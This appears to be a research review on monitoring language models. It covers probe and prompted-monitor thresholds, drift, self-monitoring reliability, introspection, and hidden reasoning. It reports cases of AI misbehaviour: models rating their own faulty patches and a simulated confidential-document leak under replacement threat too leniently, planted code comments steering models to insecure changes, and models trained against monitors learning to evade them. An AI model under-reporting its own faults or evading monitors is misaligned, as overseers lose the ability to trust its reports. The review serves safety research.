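In the browser task, 23 independent harmless cases were available to set the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive limit. Gao's method therefore sets no threshold and raises no alarms. This gives a false-positive rate of zero, which Gao doesn't count as a success, even though the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

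A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every case when false alarms must be rare. On the planted-instruction task, a monitor using average activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC ranks individual attempts, while the threshold depends on the highest score among a case's harmless attempts, and each case contains up to ten attempts. Setting the threshold this way suits a system that retries failed tasks, but not one that runs each task once.

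In the same task, the threshold also didn't carry over to new tasks. Gao had 100 harmless cases for calibration, enough for a 10% limit on false alarms, but the activation monitor flagged 18.7% of the harmless cases in the test tasks. If both sets had come from the same mix, the chance of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%. The text monitor flagged 20.0%, so the difference between the two sets of tasks affected both kinds of monitor.

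### Coarse scores from prompted models

Strict thresholds are also hard to set for prompted models, because many cases can receive the same score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With thresholds chosen for a 1% false alarm rate, Claude flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails and GPT-4o flagged 1.5%.

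The researchers then set stricter thresholds using 2,000 other legitimate emails. A new email counted as suspicious only if at most 19 of the 2,000 had scored at least as high. This reduced Claude's false-positive rate to 0.8%, and the share of unwanted emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, but the share it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave so few different scores that no threshold within the 19-email limit would have brought its false-positive rate closer to 1%.

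Averaging three answers from GPT-4o, each sampled with some randomness, produced 105 different scores. The averaged score caught 73.2% of unwanted emails at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, for three times the cost. A developer who can see the model's logits can use a cheaper score based on them, which is already finely graded. A plain yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) therefore treats each prompt as a separate classifier with its own error rates, so the developer has to change the wording to get a different balance. A probe always produces a graded score, which makes a strict threshold easier to set but not necessarily more effective.

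### Rounding errors and changed text

A threshold is also less useful if the same conversation can score above it in one run and below it in the next. This can happen because serving software processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds each result, so a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, whereas 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

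Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Khatri changed the batch size and arithmetic precision between runs, then compared the verdicts on each example.

| Where the probe read the activations | All verdicts changed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
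|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The last two columns separate examples by whether the tokens matched at every point that Khatri checked. Verdicts changed mainly when the model had generated different text. With bfloat16, a common low-precision format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in 25%. When two likely next tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny error can reverse their order, and each later token then depends on the changed text. The same change in batch size altered only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt.

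The changes went about equally in both directions. They moved the AUROC by at most 0.0005 and the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate by at most 0.34 percentage points. Rounding is therefore a minor problem compared with a threshold that doesn't suit new traffic. Khatri tested batches of at most 16 and two fairly easy tasks, so changes might be more common in larger services and on harder safety tasks.

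Khatri didn't test prompted monitors, but a similar pattern seems likely. A monitor that compares two logits at the end of the prompt should be fairly stable, unless the two are almost equal. One that writes out its reasoning first could reason differently in each run. To check an old flag, a developer should run the monitor on the saved conversation rather than generate the response again.

### Whether prompted monitors drift less on unfamiliar inputs

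A zero-shot monitor can't pick up accidental features of a training set, so its false-positive rate might change less than a probe's when the traffic changes.

Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probes' thresholds to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a collection of written instructions. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged between 12% and 26% of harmless messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The probes had trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably made new Dolly prompts score unusually low. Kramár and colleagues' probes also failed on long prompts in ways that Gemini models prompted to do the same task did not.

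Bista and colleagues tested a change of source more directly by calibrating on legitimate emails from one collection and testing on another. With a 1% target, Claude's false-positive rate was 0.6% in one direction and 0.8% in the other, while GPT-4o's was 0.0% and 1.7%. BERT, a small language model they fine-tuned on the task, reached 2.1% in the only direction with a published result. These results favour Claude, but GPT-4o drifted almost as far from the target as BERT did, and BERT is a trained text monitor, not a probe.

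Reading text instead of activations doesn't prevent drift either. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple text-based detector that flags unusual sequences of words, and its false-positive rate on real messages rose to between 12% and 17%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a check based on how similar two texts are. The check raised no false alarms on 192 calibration cases for either of two models, but flagged 7.8% and 35.9% of harmless replies when the requests and source formats changed. Neither method asks a language model a question, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model used that way would cope.

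Trained text monitors vary just as widely. When Guan and colleagues ran their monitors on responses from a small reasoning model, Qwen3Guard flagged 12.4% of harmless responses at its 5% threshold, while the rolling-mean probe flagged 3.2% at its own. The probe also caught fewer harmful responses, 56.4% compared with Qwen3Guard's 81.4%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested two other text monitors at a false-positive rate of 1%. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts were safe questions that sound dangerous. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in both cases.

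Some probes rarely raise false alarms. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for several recent open models, the best of which flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of harmless responses. At that rate, a million harmless responses would produce 100 to 200 false alarms. A developer would still need to test such a probe on their own traffic.

Prompted probing may help a probe rank unfamiliar inputs, but the developer still has to set a new threshold when the traffic changes. When *Prompted to Discriminate* tested the method on datasets the probe had not seen in training, it improved ranking but not calibration. Naming the thing to detect made little difference to the AUROC, but it helped the probe catch more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

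The evidence doesn't establish that prompted monitors drift less in general. A prompt's wording can suit one kind of input and fail on another, as Pramod and colleagues' intent prompt did. A fair test would use one kind of traffic to set thresholds for a self-monitor and a probe on the same model, then measure both on another kind without changing the thresholds.

Calibrating a monitor on real traffic reduces false alarms, but it can also show that the monitor catches fewer attacks than it seemed to. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the linear probes' 5% thresholds using messages from real users, the false-positive rates fell to 3–5%, and the average share of attacks caught fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages transferred to another better than those set on Dolly, but not exactly, so a developer should keep checking the false-positive rate as traffic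 changes.

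## Whether a model can be trusted to report on itself

A self-monitor may fail on exactly the conversations in which the model went wrong. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, though it can correct a monitor that is consistently a little too strict or too lenient. Text that misled the model might also distort its verdict, the model might rate its own work too favorably, or training might have taught it to hide its faults. These failures have different remedies, so each requires its own evidence.

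### When the same text misleads the model twice

In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation right after responding. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a jailbreak or invented persona that has persuaded Claude to help may also shape its assessment. A small separate monitor reasons less well, but the attacker didn't have to persuade it to get a harmful answer. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't bypass by arguing.

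This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and it assumes that a model that has agreed to a harmful request no longer recognises the harm. The earlier research on misuse detection gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because models answered harmful questions that they correctly classified as harmful when asked. A separate monitor could also be misled, because it reads the same persuasive text.

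An overall detection rate could hide a self-monitor's failure to report harm the model itself did. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and helps with the other 10, a self-monitor that flags only the 90 refused requests has a true-positive rate of 90% but misses all 10 that the model helped with. A developer should therefore measure the rate separately for conversations in which the model complied.

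In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) took real software issues and planted comments in the code, written to look like a maintainer's notes, that encouraged unsafe changes such as insecure database queries. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted comment, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own work as when it appeared in a new conversation. The model may have approved patches partly because it had written them, so the result doesn't show how much the planted comments influenced its verdict.

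A mistaken belief can cause a model both to answer wrongly and to predict that its answer is right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 95% on two unfamiliar questions and gets one wrong, it will probably predict success on both. The ability to report hesitation appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, but the ability to predict accuracy did not. To catch confident errors, a developer needs an outside source of truth, such as the answer key that helped probes outperform asking the model on GPT-4o's wrong answers.

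### Leniency towards the model's own work

Khullar and colleagues designed their study mainly to measure leniency. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, presenting the same kind of work in three ways. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and they asked for a rating in a follow-up question. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it within one response.

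The clearest results come from code, because a test suite shows whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve and asked for correctness ratings out of 10.

| How GPT-5's patches appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In GPT-5's earlier turn, rated by GPT-5 | 0.92 |
| In the same response as GPT-5's rating | 0.89 |
| In either of the last two formats, rated by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 |

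The AUROC fell because the model's ratings rose more for failing patches, which a monitor most needs to catch, than for working ones. An equal rise in all the ratings would have left the AUROC unchanged.

The leniency appeared when the work was in the model's own turn, and it was usually strongest when the model had written that work. The wording of the question doesn't explain the effect, since Claude had no trouble with the same formats. Telling a model in words that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. A developer who tests a self-monitor on stored transcripts from other models could therefore miss most of the problem and set the wrong threshold.

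Some errors were extreme. In a simulation where an email assistant faces replacement and can leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the conversation where it had happened. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

These results count against the cheapest way of asking, a follow-up question that reuses the KV cache, because it leaves the work in the model's own turn. Copying the conversation into a new one removes that cue but, in the earlier 2,000-token example, raises the monitoring cost from 4% to 104% of the serving cost. Khullar and colleagues warn developers about this trade-off.

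The effect probably matters less when the model is assessing a user's request, which it didn't write, than when Claude has to report its own unauthorised actions. Most of Anthropic's self-assessment concerns user requests. The experiments used short, simple tasks and models that are now old, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions on current models is uncertain.

Researchers have worried about a more deliberate form of leniency, in which copies of a misaligned model collude by not reporting each other. Khullar and colleagues found similar consequences in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. So a model's failure to report its own bad actions is weak evidence of collusion, and showing that a model isn't scheming doesn't show that it can monitor itself reliably.

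### Training that could teach a model to hide faults

A model might also notice a fault and fail to report it because of its training, though there is less direct evidence on this. Li, Phuong and Tan's 2025 experiments showed that training models to admit factual errors made them more likely to confess hidden objectives. This is encouraging, but it also means that willingness to confess depends on training, and rewarding answers that mention no problems might reduce it.

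*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) shows that a model's answer can omit something its activations contain. The researchers added a vector for a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while the model processed earlier text, then asked whether it had noticed anything. The model almost always said no. But when they converted activations from the middle layers into predicted words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers.

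When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in language models, the share of planted concepts the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts was present, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.2 bits, so even the better answers lacked much of the information.

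The experiment concerned planted concepts, not misconduct, and nothing suggests that the model was protecting itself. Training models to deny having mental states could produce the same denials. The cause may not matter much to a developer, since a flat denial is uninformative either way. The result favours a probe on the middle layers, but it also shows how much a better question can improve self-monitoring.

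### Whether the question gives the model a cue

Asking a model about its conduct can reveal to it that it is being monitored. A probe without a prompt avoids this because it adds nothing to the conversation. If a model had learned to give reassuring answers to monitoring questions, such a probe could still read the activations from before any question was asked. Prompted probing, which Tillman and Mossing recommend for its accuracy, lacks this advantage because it adds a prompt.

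A model that flags its own errors when asked is not concealing them. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its failing patches from its working ones almost perfectly. Telling the model that it had written a patch barely changed the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' tests, although a model trying to protect itself should have reacted. Claude Fable 5 likewise flagged nearly all the conversations that Zhang and colleagues' stronger classifier marked as high-priority, though many of the faults in them would have been the user's. The leniency in these experiments looks more like a side effect of the conversation's format than deliberate concealment.

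That is a good reason to ask today's models, but it covers only the models and faults that researchers have tested. A model could report small errors, such as most failing patches, and conceal serious ones. Each new model needs to be tested with faults the developer already knows about. Not asking the model isn't a complete safeguard either, because it may infer from its training or surroundings that someone is monitoring it.

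### Monitoring a model whose reasoning is hidden

A model's text can leave out what influenced its answer, even without any concealment. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints that researchers had planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Some newer designs replace the written reasoning steps with a few vectors, which saves computation but leaves a text monitor with only the final answer.

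*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests how well different monitors handle this, using four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. One version answers immediately, one writes out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in hidden vectors. CODI learns mainly from the final answer and from a version of itself that reasons in writing. SIM-CoT also learns to make each vector correspond to one written step.

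The task was to detect when a model relied on a hint. In the hinted version of each question, the user says what they think the answer is and asks for the model's opinion. A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hints were always correct, so the monitor had to distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that would have found it anyway. Wrong hints would have made the task trivial, because a model that repeats an unlikely wrong answer has almost certainly copied it.

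Some of the original models hardly used the hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all four versions to exploit them. The version with written reasoning then solved 98.6% of the mathematics problems with the hint and 59.5% without it.

The monitors received only the hinted run. One was Qwen3-14B, a separate model prompted to look for reliance on the hint in the written reasoning. Others were language models fine-tuned to read the monitored model's output. The probe combined activations from all layers at the tokens of the final answer and was trained on the same labels as the fine-tuned monitors. Each pair of figures in the table gives the AUROC on familiar questions, then on questions from a different dataset. The figures for familiar questions are calculated from the published changes.

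| Model's reasoning | Mathematics, fine-tuned text monitor | Mathematics, probe | General questions, fine-tuned text monitor | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Hidden, CODI | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.64 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Hidden, SIM-CoT | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.53 |

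When prompted, Qwen scored 0.88 and 0.87 on mathematics with written reasoning, close to the trained monitors even though it had no labels. On general questions it scored only 0.67 and 0.62.

Written reasoning helped the text monitor in mathematics because it often contradicted the copied answer. The final answer disagreed with the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On general common-sense questions, a model can write plausible support for almost any option. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the cases where the model relied on the hint with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

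The researchers also tried to turn the hidden vectors back into words. In mathematics, the words often included numbers from the calculation, and a text monitor that read the words reached an AUROC of 0.89 on both hidden versions. On general questions, the words were mostly unreadable, and the monitor did no better with them than with the answer alone.

The probe's lead on general questions, 0.81 against 0.68 with written reasoning, suggests that activations can contain information missing from the text. But that lead was unreliable on new questions. For SIM-CoT, the probe fell to 0.53, below the 0.63 from flagging every answer that matched the hint.

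The probe may also have learned to recognise difficult questions instead of reliance on a hint. A model that follows almost every correct hint relies on the hint whenever it would have got the question wrong alone, so a probe that recognises difficult questions would do well without detecting the hint's influence. The text monitor scored 0.87 on mathematics for the version with no reasoning, which suggests that such indirect clues predict reliance well.

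The experiment used one very small model that had learned to rely on hints through fine-tuning. The prompted monitor was a separate model, so the study compares probes with monitoring by another model, not with self-reports.

### What a model's own activations add

Researchers can test whether a probe detects the state of a particular model or just the difficulty of the question by training a second probe on a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted from the question alone whether one of the models would answer correctly. One probe used that model's activations, and the others used activations from a different model processing the same question.

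On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's results on the factual questions would therefore be right about Llama on roughly 80% of them without any information from Llama.

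Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave a consistent advantage of about 5%, which grew in the deeper layers, where the model may be retrieving memorized facts. There was still no advantage on math questions. Predictions were also much less accurate overall on this set of questions.

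This makes sense because which facts a model has learned depends on its weights and does not appear in the conversation. An outside reader can tell that a question is obscure, but not whether this model can answer it correctly. By the same reasoning, reading activations should help least when the target, such as a violent story, is fully visible in the text.

Even on factual questions, a probe reading a model's activations can mistake a wrongly remembered fact for a correct one, just as a model monitoring itself can. Ashuach and colleagues cite research in which the activations behind the two were indistinguishable, and other research that traced much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions.

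### Whether a model knows more about itself than a reader does

Most monitoring questions require no self-knowledge. For example, a model only has to read a conversation to judge whether it contains violence. Self-knowledge matters when the developer asks about something the text doesn't show, such as whether the model relied on a hint or was pursuing another goal.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a definition of introspection that suits the choice a developer faces. A model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. If another model can answer equally well with the same computation, asking the monitored model has no special value.

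Some apparent successes fail this standard. In one study, a model wrote a sentence and could then identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that Song and colleagues traced this ability to the style of the sentence. A different model guessed the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence.

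*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence on models' self-knowledge mixed. It describes one experiment that favours self-knowledge, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also reports that a model's judgements of grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

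Much of the recent debate concerns whether models can detect concepts planted in their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding vectors for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they detected an injected thought. They sometimes detected and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Some models could also distinguish their own earlier output from text that a researcher had inserted in its place, which may help explain why models are most lenient towards work they really produced.

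Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by detecting something unusual, without identifying the change as internal. They added a condition in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the original result, but when asked to choose between a change in the prompt, a change in the activations and no change, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the activations, while Qwen strongly favoured "no change".

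Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In one test, the label described how strongly a model held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. Simple classifiers that received only the names, before the model had processed them in context, matched or beat the models' predictions. Llama-3-70B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier.

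In his review *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated a year of planted-concept experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. Only the companies that made the most promising models can run such tests on them, so Shiller leaves the question open but puts the burden of proof on those companies' researchers.

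Current models also can't report some much simpler facts about themselves. In quick tests, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that frontier models without a system prompt could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general capability. Letting models run tests on themselves barely changed their estimates.

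For now, a developer should trust a self-monitor no more than another capable model reading the same text. Its explanation of why it did something may give an investigator a useful lead, but the investigator needs to confirm it by checking the model's behaviour or running an experiment, such as removing the hint and repeating the task.

### Activations under training pressure

Probes don't require a model to answer questions about itself, but further training can make them less reliable. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models trained against a monitor learned to pass its checks without behaving better. This happened both with monitors that read the model's written reasoning and with probes. A probe trained earlier may then give low scores to behaviour it used to detect. Some probes that combine evidence from many tokens have held up better, but they might still fail under a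 different training method.

A developer can unintentionally select for behaviour that a monitor misses. If a developer deletes every training example that a probe flags, the remaining examples favour behaviour the probe doesn't detect, even though the probe's score is not part of the reward. The same applies to a self-monitor whose answers decide which examples to keep. A monitor that has influenced training therefore needs testing on cases labelled by some other means, such as failed software tests or a comparison of answers with and without a hint. A developer can learn more from a second monitor that played no part in training.
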